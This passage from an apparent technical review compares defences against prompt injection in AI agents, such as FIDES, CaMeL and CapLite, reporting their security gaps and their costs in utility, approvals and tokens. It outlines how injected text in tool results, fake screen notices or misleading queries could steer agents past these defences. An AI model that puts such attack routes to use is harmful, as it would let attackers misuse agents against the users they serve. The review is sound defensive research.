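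This exclusion affects how to read the results for FIDES. With policies switched on, AgentDojo's automatic checks counted three successful injections against FIDES and 14 against a simpler planner that only passes variables. Costa and colleagues inspected the runs by hand and reduced both counts to zero. Across the planners, the benchmark had counted some of the removed attacks as successful even though the policy blocked the tool call. Others led to actions the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message with no links and no confidential information. The rest were text-to-text attacks. The zero counts mean that no attack broke the policies, but some injected text still affected what the agent did or wrote.

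Relative security also doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing to the attacker. An injection that deletes Alice's mailbox could pass, because the test concerns only what the attacker learns. FIDES's trusted-action policy covers such actions, but explicit secrecy does not.

Another gap is timing, which Costa and colleagues leave out of their model, along with the length of network packets. The fence theorem assumes an attacker who cannot see when each step happens. Dongol also defines one who can see this, and some agents that are secure against the first attacker leak information to the second. The theorem holds against the second attacker only if the plan's choice of steps does not depend on secrets.

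PlanTERS also leaves out tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. A search query could reveal private data, and the attacker could choose the results after seeing the query. Many agents use search tools, so this excludes a common case.

The FIDES proofs assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they do not cover tool poisoning. Dongol puts tool poisoning outside his main scope but shows in an appendix how a fence could address it. The agent would treat the descriptions as untrusted content, read them first, and then revoke every tool except the one it needs for the user's request. Revoking only the tools from the server that supplied the malicious description would not be enough, because the description can make the model misuse a tool from a trusted server.

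A planner can also make a mistake with no attacker involved. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines, which were untrusted. The planner judged a large payment suspicious without reading its subject line and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the decision rested only on trusted data. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, even though the planner lacked information it needed for the decision.

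### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present a rival defence called FlowSeal. They write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. If they are right, FIDES is not a deterministic defence, and an attacker who confuses the model could get past it.

The published algorithm for FIDES contradicts this claim. In outline, its main loop works as follows:

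```
Get the next action from the planner.

If the action is a model query:
    send the conversation to the model
    label the answer with the labels of everything sent

If the action is a tool call:
    if policy(call) is false, abort
    otherwise run the tool and label its result

If the action is a final reply:
    return it
```

The model proposes the next call in the first branch of the loop. In the second, a policy function that the developer supplies checks the call using the labels attached to it and its arguments. The loop does not use the model to judge whether the call is acceptable or to assign its labels.

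The model influences which calls reach the check, because it chooses when to inspect a variable and which tool to request. If it chooses badly, it may fail at the user's task, but it cannot approve its own calls.

Costa and colleagues' tests of FIDES also suggest that code, rather than the model, enforces the policy. By their corrected count, 21 injections succeeded with the policy checks switched off and none with them on, using GPT-4o in both cases.

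FIDES could still be vulnerable to the attacks that concern Shim and colleagues, which use misleading queries addressed to the agent rather than instructions hidden in tool results. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted. If a developer let outsiders send requests through the same channel, FIDES would label those requests as trusted, and the trusted-action policy could allow the resulting calls. The permitted-flow policy would still stop the agent from sending data to anyone who is not a permitted reader, but it would not stop the agent from revealing information through its choice of actions, which explicit secrecy does not cover.

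Shim and colleagues did not test this. They left FIDES out of their experiments because it was designed for a different purpose and its implementation, a notebook built on Microsoft's Agent Framework, did not fit their benchmark.

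## Tasks these designs cannot perform

The designs described so far limit how much untrusted data can influence an agent's next action, but some tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on that data. For example, a user who asks an agent to complete today's to-do list has not specified the actions, so the agent has to take them from the list. Costa and colleagues define this kind of task formally and use the definition to work out which planners can complete it.

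### Data independence and realisability

In their model, a task consists of the user's request, the available tools and a set D of datastores the agent might face. Each datastore d is one possible state of the tools' data, such as one possible mailbox. Below, Solve(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is d, and Run(d) is the sequence the agent actually produces. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply.

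```
A task is data-independent if there is one sequence s such that
    for every d in D:   s ∈ Solve(d)

A planner realises a task if
    for every d in D:   Run(d) ∈ Solve(d)
```

A task is data-independent if a single sequence is correct for every mailbox, and data-dependent otherwise. A planner realises a task if it produces a correct sequence for each mailbox, even if the sequences differ.

A request to tell Ann that a meeting has moved to 3 p.m. is data-independent, because the same call works whatever the mailbox contains. Costa and colleagues also count forwarding three emails as data-independent, although the forwarded text varies. This makes sense only if one compares the calls before the program fills in the variables, when "Send `$VAR1` to Bob" is the same call for every mailbox.

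A planner that never sees tool results can complete a task for every datastore only if the task is data-independent, meaning that one sequence of calls works for all of them. The planner's input is the request, the tool descriptions and the variable names. These are the same for every datastore, so it makes the same calls each time. A more capable model could not complete data-dependent tasks either, because they require different calls from identical inputs.

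A benchmark usually tests a planner on only one datastore, so a planner can pass by guessing. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that could pass variables along but could not inspect them or consult a quarantined model. Such a planner should not be able to complete any of AgentDojo's Travel tasks, but with GPT-4o it completed 43% of them. For instance, it recommended highly rated hotels without seeing any ratings. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 2%.

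A plan written as a program can do more than a fixed list of calls, because the interpreter can branch on data the planner never sees. For the earlier request to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting invitation, the program can include a branch that creates the event only if a quarantined model finds an invitation. Programs can therefore handle data-dependent tasks, but only when the planner can foresee the cases.

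### Where a fixed plan fails

The table below applies these definitions to four requests. A fixed plan here is a list of calls with no branches, and the calls may include queries to a quarantined model.

| Request | Type of task | Calls the planner can fix in advance | Where the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward my latest three emails to Bob | Data-independent | Read the emails; send them | It does not fail |
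| Pay the bill in this email | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Read the email; extract the amount and account; pay | At the payment, if the policy requires a trusted account number |
| Complete today's to-do list | Data-dependent | Read the list | At the first call after reading the list |
| Find out why this program crashes and fix it | Data-dependent | Run the program | At the first call after reading the error message |

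*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks, gives the example of a request to pay a bill saved as a file, which an agent can plan in full. The agent reads the file and then sends the money. The account number is a problem because it comes from untrusted text, as with the altered invoice. The plan would also fail if the bill told customers to pay through a website, because it has no step for that.

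The planner cannot choose tools for the to-do list before seeing its items, because "Send Ann the budget" and "book a table for Friday" need different calls. FIDES could have a quarantined model pick from a fixed set of actions, but that covers only the kinds of task the planner included in the set.

Whether an agent can complete the list also depends on who can write to it. If only the user can, its text is trusted and FIDES's planner can read it and continue, but a planner that had to fix its calls in advance would still fail. If colleagues can add tasks, completing the list means following other people's instructions, which the defence is meant to prevent. An integrity label cannot distinguish a colleague's genuine task from an injected one if both arrive through the same untrusted field.

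Debugging requires a series of such decisions. The agent chooses which file to open based on the error message, chooses a change based on the file's contents, and may get a different error on the next run. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), a comparison of planning methods, describes step-by-step planning as particularly useful for exploratory tasks like this, in which an agent must gather information before it can plan.

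A program could instead make a fixed number of attempts, each time asking a quarantined model to read the error and correct the code. But if the error message contains text from a third-party package, the corrected code is untrusted too. Running it would be a consequential action based on untrusted data, so the agent would need a sandbox or a person's approval.

### Databases, code and email

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an agent that uses a company's databases to answer questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. Without restrictions, the agent writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and looks at the results. It may then write another query, or code to analyse the data or draw a chart. It repeats this until it decides it can answer the question.

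If outsiders can write to the database, a record may contain an injection. The secure design therefore has the model write the query and the analysis code in advance, and only the code processes the data. The agent can still run a single query and chart the results, but it can no longer judge whether they answer the question. If the query looked for 2024 sales under a product name that the company had since changed, the agent would draw an empty chart, whereas an unrestricted agent would see that the table was empty and try another name.

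Code could check for an empty table, but it cannot easily recognise every plausible but inadequate result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking the user to judge the answer. That restores the missing step, but it assumes that the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the agent is meant for people who do not know SQL.

A software-engineering agent that sees outside documentation only as a formal description of functions can miss instructions for using them. The description can list a library's `connect` and `query` functions and their arguments, but it leaves out a warning that `connect` must be called first, or an example showing how to handle a timeout.

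The alternative is to let the agent read only trusted documentation when it takes sensitive actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this makes the agent significantly less useful. Neither design handles error messages, where the agent needs the specific text that a strict format would remove.

They are much more optimistic about the email and calendar assistant, whose choice of actions should rarely depend on what other people have written. Summarising a project's status or notifying regular collaborators about a holiday fits this description.

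Another of their examples fits less well. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email "with the information the sender is requesting", based on recent emails. If the answer is in the mailbox, the same plan can serve every email: extract the question, search for the answer, draft a reply and send it. If the sender wants a free time slot or a file, the assistant needs the calendar or the file store instead, but a program can include a branch for each source. However, the user has made the task easier to plan by limiting it to recent emails. A busy person might prefer to ask the assistant to deal with the email, which is harder to plan for.

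How much usefulness an email assistant loses under these designs depends partly on what it is used for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say it should not take new instructions from untrusted data. For someone whose job is largely to act on colleagues' emails, that rule would exclude many of the tasks they want to delegate.

### How common data-dependent tasks are

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

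| Suite | Data-independent | Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

Only 2 of the 40 Workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, are data-dependent. This supports the optimistic view of email assistants. The share is over 40% in Banking and Slack, where many tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file or on a web page.

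Li and colleagues count only 6 of the same 97 tasks as requiring dynamic planning, compared with 20 data-dependent tasks in the other classification. The two groups probably used different criteria. A task with one foreseeable condition is data-dependent under the formal definition, but an agent can plan for it in advance. Depending on the definition, between 6% and 21% of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on the data.

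Neither figure shows how often real users ask for such tasks, because researchers wrote the benchmark. Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo understates the problem because its tasks average only 3.5 steps and its data rarely contains instructions an agent should follow, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. *Kaer* (2026), a paper on replanning in teams of agents, also notes that existing benchmarks were not designed to require it.

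The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps each. Every task requires dynamic planning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, whereas an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53%. Li and colleagues say CaMeL failed because it relies on a program written in advance. But they chose tasks for these features, so AgentDyn doesn't measure how common such tasks are. A count of real users' requests would show this, but none seems to have been published.

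*AutoDojo* (2026), a study that generates new attacks on agents, suggests that using a weaker defence for open-ended tasks and fixed plans for the rest would be risky. It groups tasks by how fully the user's request specifies the actions. Across all combinations of defence and attack, the highest success rate for attacks on fully specified tasks was 25.4% in AgentDyn's software suite and 15.3% in its shopping suite. When the request left the actions open, the highest rate was 77.8% in both suites. The daily-life suite showed no such pattern, possibly because agents there made similar calls for every type of task and so met a similar number of injections.

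### Losses of principle and losses of engineering

A benchmark score does not show why an agent failed. Some failures follow from the security guarantee, so a better model cannot remove them. Others come from a weak model, a poorly documented tool or an overly strict check, and developers can fix these without reducing security.

Tasks that require reading a file and following its instructions belong to the first group. When FIDES's planner reads an untrusted file in a Banking task, its context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment. For this reason, Costa and colleagues describe many of FIDES's failures as intended. Under the policies they tested, a perfect model should complete all 77 data-independent tasks, which make up 79% of the benchmark. It could also complete a data-dependent task if no necessary step broke a policy.

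Failures on those 77 tasks are engineering failures. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted channel names needlessly restricted what it could do next. It also confused variable names. In another case, the user wanted a password-reset link from the mailbox, and the planner failed because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner with access to the labels could restrict its search to trusted addresses.

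Another engineering problem is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. If the planner expects a list of names and the tool returns a table, the program fails even though the plan was sound. Describing the output format to the planner in advance, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did, removes this problem without exposing the planner to any of the data.

*PlanGuard* shows how large an engineering loss can be. In tests based on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, its exact comparison of calls wrongly blocked 27% of harmless cases in one group and 38% in the other when used alone. Even writing a date as `last_week` instead of `lastweek` could cause a mismatch. Adding the second stage, in which a model judges whether a difference matters, reduced these rates to 1% and 3%, so most of the failures were due to wording. A developer could keep the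 check deterministic by using ordinary code to convert dates and similar values to a standard form before comparing them.

It is unclear whether CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn reflects a limit of its design. The programs it wrote failed, but others might have succeeded. For example, one obstacle in the benchmark is a one-time password that arrives by email when the agent logs in to a site. A planner could foresee this and include a step to fetch the password, so planning in advance does not make this failure inevitable.

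### Agents that operate a browser or a computer

Planning in advance is especially difficult for agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They normally take a new screenshot after each action, because a window may open in an unexpected place or a website may display a notice. A call such as `click(450, 200)` could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position.

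Foerster and colleagues found that these agents can still follow a plan written before they see the screen. A planner cannot list every screen, but it can often predict the few situations that matter at each step. Their planner writes a single program with a branch for each situation. At each decision, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call checks that description against a condition the planner wrote, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the corresponding branch.

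These plans are much larger than those for AgentDojo:

| Average plan | Tool calls | Branches | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4.9 | 3.7 | 52 |
| Computer use, without the observe-and-check method | 19.8 | 11.3 | 72 |
| Computer use, with the method | 41.1 | 39.7 | 213 |

About half of each plan is fallback steps that do not run, but including them still makes a large difference. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications, the method raised the share completed within three attempts from 18% to 58%.

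The design retained up to 57% of the performance of an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it completed 31 of the same 109 tasks, or 28%. Those 109 tasks appear to be the ones the undefended agent had solved. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the 57% figure is an upper bound, because it assumes someone can pick out the successful plan. On a user's own computer, a failed attempt might also leave files changed or messages sent.

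They also report that the design improved the results of UITars, a small open-source agent, from 24.4% to 29% across all of OSWorld. The 29% figure is based on three attempts and includes 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. With those 30 tasks included, the single-attempt result is 22%, slightly below the undefended agent's 24.4%.

Part of the remaining loss is an engineering problem, because better planning models wrote better fallbacks. Of the nine tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, with 12. Weaker models often left out branches for unexpected screens. Changing the agent that located and clicked things on the screen made little difference.

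The larger obstacle is a request that omits the starting point. "Increase font here" is clear only to someone who can see where "here" is. A planner that cannot see the screen must allow for many possible documents and selections, and each uncertainty multiplies the number of branches. Foerster and colleagues name data dependence as the main limit on their design, although they argue that many tasks only seem data-dependent and that better prompts can make them predictable. These tasks are still formally data-dependent, but a program can cover their cases.

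Choosing one step at a time did not solve the problem. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version based on FIDES that called the planner again after every action but still hid the screen from it. It completed 33% of the 60 tasks in one attempt, compared with 42% for the complete plan. It used about 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the complete plan used about twice as many.

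More branches also give an attacker more places to steer the agent, as with the fake cookie notice described earlier. A policy offers less protection for `click` than for an email tool, because a call to `click` gives the code only coordinates. The system has to work out what the click would do before it can decide whether to allow it.

Learning a website's structure beforehand can reduce the uncertainty. *ActionEngine* (2026) stores a map of a site's pages and the operations available on each. Its planner writes a complete program using operations such as opening the first post, and ordinary code works out the clicks. This removes much of the guesswork about layout, but not about what the post will contain. To defend against injection, the system would also need a map that attackers could not influence. It repairs its map and plan after a failure, and if the repairing model reads the page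 that caused the failure, untrusted text could affect the plan again.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead shows the planner a partly masked screen at each step. The planner holds hidden text in variables, and the results of its calls carry integrity labels. In one example, the agent installs a text editor add-on. The planner types a download command in which part of the web address is a variable it cannot read, then confirms that the expected item is present before finishing. It can react to what has happened without reading everything on the screen. But the hidden text still determines part of the address, so a malicious page could make the agent install different software unless a policy checks the address.

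## How much utility is lost

The utility lost to a defence is the difference between two task completion rates, so it depends on which agent serves as the baseline. In 2025 tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues found that FIDES had a completion rate 34 percentage points lower than an agent with no restrictions, but 8 points higher than a basic agent that had to obey the same policies.

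The loss of utility also depends on what happens when a policy blocks a call that the user wanted. In most tests the call fails, and the task often fails with it. A real product could instead ask the user to approve the call and then continue.

### Completion rates and approvals

Kolluri and colleagues measure how many tasks an agent completes together with how often it needs a person's approval. Their first measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with any number of approvals. Their second measure, the approval load, is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

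```
For n tasks, where task i needs v(i) approvals:

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(i) ≤ k) / n
Load  = sum of v(i) over the completed tasks
```

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0 |
| C | Yes | 1 |
| D | Yes | 3 |
| E | No | Not counted |

The agent completes A and B without help, so TCR@0 is 40%. Allowing one approval per task adds C and raises the rate to 60%. A second approval makes no difference, because D needs three. With unlimited approvals the rate is 80%, and the load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

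Task E adds nothing to the load because it failed, even if the agent asked for several approvals first. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a user would probably have stopped the agent. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy and made no progress.

Under this rule, an agent can lower its load by failing more often. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8, compared with 59.4 for an undefended agent that needed approval for every consequential action. But FIDES also completed fewer tasks, 56% against 72%. FIDES needed about 0.14 approvals per completed task and the undefended agent 0.85, so most of the reduction in load did not come from failing more often.

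No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have granted it.

### Unequal baselines

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies of FIDES, CaMeL and RTBAS made an unequal comparison. The studies gave the defended agent no approvals (TCR@0), so any call that broke a policy failed. They let the undefended agent make every call unchecked, which gives it the same score as if a person had approved everything (TCR@∞).

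Many real agents already ask for approval. For example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tools by itself in Visual Studio Code but asks the user before running others. An undefended agent that follows this rule can complete a task at k = 0 only if the task needs no consequential action.

Kolluri and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on AgentDojo without attacks and reported the following completion rates, in percent:

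| Model | Undefended, unlimited approvals | Undefended, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | FIDES, unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 28.0 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 32.8 | 53.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 35.1 | 57.1 | 78.9 |

With GPT-5, FIDES scores 15 points lower than the undefended agent under the earlier method of comparison (57.1% against 72.3%). FIDES scores 22 points higher if neither agent gets any approvals, and almost 7 points higher if both get unlimited approvals. With one approval per task, FIDES reaches 72.7%, about the same as the undefended agent with unlimited approvals.

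Part of the gain at k = 0 comes from labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues also tested a basic planner that tracked labels but hid nothing from the model. With unlimited approvals, it completed the same number of tasks as the undefended agent. With no approvals, it completed 43.4% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 35.1% for the undefended agent, because the labels showed that some consequential actions complied with the policy and needed no approval.

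FIDES completed more tasks without help than this basic planner, but with GPT-5 its approval load was no lower, at 41.3 compared with the planner's 40.4. Fewer of its completed tasks needed human approval, but those that did needed about two approvals each, compared with 1.4 for the planner.

Whether the earlier comparison is unfair depends on what a developer would use instead of FIDES. If they would use an agent that asks before every consequential action, Kolluri and colleagues' comparison at k = 0 is the relevant one. If they would use an agent that acts without asking and relies on a probabilistic defence, they do lose 12 to 22 points by choosing FIDES without approvals. The earlier method measures that loss correctly but doesn't count the risk they avoid.

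### FIDES in the 2025 tests

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner, running each with and without policy checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when there were no attacks, averaged over five runs. The last column is the simple average of the four suites.

| Model and planner | Policies | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
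| GPT-4o, basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 83.9 |
| o1, FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1, basic | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.7 |

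With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's using GPT-4o and 16 points higher using o1. With policies off, it was 23.7 points lower using GPT-4o and 6.3 points lower using o1. The paper's introduction gives only the o1 figure for the utility lost to FIDES's machinery.

The sign changes because FIDES makes tasks harder for the model but helps it avoid policy violations. The planner has to pass variables it cannot read and decide when to consult the quarantined model. GPT-4o could do both, but not consistently. With policies off, the added difficulty brings no benefit, so FIDES scores lower.

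The basic planner reads untrusted data directly, so when policies are on, they block many of its later calls. Turning them on lowered its average score with GPT-4o by 42 points. FIDES lost 11 points because its context often stayed trusted. FIDES therefore had the higher average with policies on, although it had the lower one without them.

Travel was the exception. Many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the planner has read untrusted data, as long as no confidential data goes to people who shouldn't see it. The basic planner therefore lost nothing there, and the extra machinery in FIDES was only a disadvantage. FIDES trailed the basic planner by 32 points with GPT-4o, but by only 7 with o1.

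Small differences in these scores mean little. In Travel, the basic planner with GPT-4o scored 3 points higher with policies on than off, even though a policy can only block calls. With policies off, the standard deviation across runs in that suite was 5.5 points for the basic planner and 10 for FIDES.

The measured loss also depends on how results are averaged. FIDES with policies scores 34 points below the unrestricted GPT-4o planner if each suite counts equally, but 30 points below if each task does. The 30-point gap matches the loss of "up to 30%" that Kolluri and colleagues attribute to earlier tests of FIDES and CaMeL.

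The utility gap narrows when the benchmark includes attacks. The unrestricted GPT-4o planner's average fell from 84% to 72%, while FIDES with policies stayed at about 50%. The unrestricted planner also carried out 152 injections, by Costa and colleagues' corrected count.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. With all tasks weighted equally, the undefended GPT-4o agent completed 82% of tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests but 72% in Kolluri and colleagues'. FIDES without approvals scored about the same in both (52% and 50%). Subtracting one paper's FIDES score from the other's baseline could therefore change the apparent utility loss by about 10 percentage points.

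### CaMeL in later tests

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Losses were larger in later tests, most of which used smaller models.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49 tasks, or 51%. The completion rate was highest in Workspace, at 28 of 40 tasks, and lowest in Slack, at 6 of 21. This fits Costa and colleagues' finding that data-dependent tasks are rare in Workspace and common in Slack.

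At least 17 of the 48 unsuccessful tasks ended because CaMeL's policy blocked the plan. In another 22, the policy allowed the plan, but the plan did not do what the user asked. Nikolaou and colleagues expect fewer failures of this second kind with stronger planning models. They did not test an undefended agent, so their results do not show how many tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 would have completed without CaMeL.

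*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences and an undefended agent on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for the undefended agent.

Some of this loss came from programs that would not run. CaMeL lets the model try up to ten times to repair a faulty program, but on eight of the 15 models the final version still failed in more than 15% of runs. With IBM's Granite-4.2-8B, it failed in 68% of runs because the model returned no code.

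CaMeL still lost utility when nearly all runs produced a runnable program. With Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, only 3.3% of runs ended without one, but CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks, compared with 81.4% for the undefended agent.

The utility loss also did not shrink as the models improved. CaMeL lost 7 points with the smallest Qwen3 model and 36 with the largest, because the undefended agent improved more than CaMeL did. Xu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made CaMeL look worse, since Costa and colleagues found that FIDES did much better with a reasoning model. These results therefore do not rule out Peters-Gill and colleagues' prediction for the most capable models.

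### CapLite

Xu and colleagues trace many of these failures to a design choice in CaMeL and several other defences, which have the agent's own model write what the security code then enforces. The model writes a program in CaMeL, a policy stating which calls are allowed in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence of calls with a checklist for their arguments in DRIFT. A small model may write a faulty program, which makes the task fail, or a policy that allows too much, which can let an attack succeed.

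The proposed alternative, CapLite, derives its policy from the tool definitions by fixed rules. Code classifies a tool as read-only or write by the verbs in its name and description, such as "get" or "send". For write tools, it also marks the arguments that determine whom or what the call affects, including recipients, amounts and file identifiers. Each marked argument must exactly match a value in the user's request. A request that mentions $100 therefore does not permit a payment of $1, even though "100" contains the digit "1".

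For the request to send today's schedule to John Doe at an address the user gives, CapLite would work like this:

1. A planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It fixes the write calls, here one email to John Doe, and leaves a placeholder for the body.
2. A reader looks up the calendar. It can choose its read calls as it goes but cannot add a write call.
3. The model fills the placeholders. It can write free text for the body, but for other open arguments it may only choose among values that code has extracted from the tool results.
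4. A runtime monitor, the Mediator, checks the tool and the recipient. It allows the email because the user stated the address.
5. A reporter tells the user what happened.

As under plan-then-execute, an injection in the calendar can change the email's body but not its recipient. If the user had asked the agent to find Bob's address in an email, CapLite would have needed confirmation, because the request did not state the address. CapLite received no confirmations in the tests, and these tasks counted as failures, so the results are for CapLite at k = 0.

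The table shows averages over all 15 models. The attacks use AgentDojo's standard text. The count excludes an attack goal that only involves getting a sentence into the final answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
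| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

No attack succeeded against CapLite, which on average completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. But without an attack, it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The comparison with CaMeL also varied by model. Under attack, CapLite was 21 points ahead with Granite-4.2-8B, which rarely produced a CaMeL program, and 13.5 points behind with Gemma-4-12B, which usually did. CapLite's plans are lists of calls, so they cannot loop over records or branch on what the records contain.

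Approvals explain only a small part of CapLite's loss. Of its 1,046 failures without attacks, 123 involved a request for confirmation. If a user had answered every request and all of those tasks had then succeeded, the completion rate would have risen from 28% to 37%, still far below 59%. The largest group of failures, 43%, came from plans with missing or wrong write calls. In another 38%, the agent finished without being stopped but got the task wrong.

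Xu and colleagues also tested eight of the models with one component removed at a time. Without the Mediator, the completion rate without attacks rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Removing it also removed the filter that limits recipients and similar arguments to values in the request, so the agent could take these arguments from tool results.

The undefended agent completed 47.2% of tasks on the same eight models. Removing the Mediator therefore recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest must come from other parts of the design and from the models' difficulty in using it. The restrictions that remained without the Mediator, such as fixing the write calls in advance, apparently stopped more than 90% of the 1,258 attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent.

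In another test, Xu and colleagues let the planner add write calls after it had read the data. This raised the completion rate by 2.1 points but let 53 attacks through. Even with the Mediator, an injection could add a call if the attacker's goal used only values from the user's request.

### Tokens and time

A defence can also make an agent slower and more expensive. Kolluri and colleagues used their logs to estimate the cost of FIDES with GPT-4o. Their baseline was the basic planner with labels, which makes no extra model calls.

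| Suite | Cost per task, basic | Cost per task, FIDES | Turns, basic | Turns, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.38 cents | 1.54 cents | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Slack | 0.51 cents | 2.21 cents | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Travel | 1.07 cents | 3.28 cents | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Workspace | 1.04 cents | 1.67 cents | 3.0 | 4.1 |

FIDES cost between 1.6 and 4.3 times as much and took about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many turns. Kolluri and colleagues use turns as a rough guide to running time because they did not record it. The extra turns come mainly from consulting the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues did not try to make FIDES efficient. It queries the quarantined model and calls tools one at a time, so grouping the queries and running the tool calls in parallel would reduce the overhead.

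CaMeL's reported overhead varies widely. Xu and colleagues found that it used 3.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because each failed program led to more model calls. In one Slack task, a small Qwen model made 30 calls under CaMeL without running a tool, while CapLite completed the same task with four calls.

*ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence that audits tool calls before they run, reports results for CaMeL on the AgentDyn benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. CaMeL completed no tasks, while the undefended agent completed 35%. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, compared with 51% of those on the undefended agent. CaMeL took 212 seconds per task, compared with 54 for the undefended agent, and used about twice as many tokens.

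*AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that tests whether a tool call depends on injected text, found a much larger slowdown on AgentDojo. The undefended agent took 11 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 with Llama 3.3 70B, while CaMeL and IPIGuard were 10 to 100 times slower. The two papers used different tasks, models and attacks, so their figures do not establish a single slowdown factor for CaMeL. Attacks can also distort the undefended baseline, because an agent without a defence spends extra tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions.

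An agent can use little time or few tokens per run simply because it gives up early. In *ActGuard*'s tests, an agent with a filter that removes unneeded tools at the start took only 25 seconds per task but completed just 5% of tasks. Dividing the tokens per run by the completion rate under attack gives about 59,000 tokens per completed task for CapLite, 56,000 for the undefended agent and 344,000 for CaMeL. CapLite uses far fewer tokens per run than the undefended agent but about as many per completed task, which is still far fewer than CaMeL.

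### Results on newer models

The newest model Kolluri and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced as its flagship. The strongest current models may lose more or less utility under FIDES than the models tested did.

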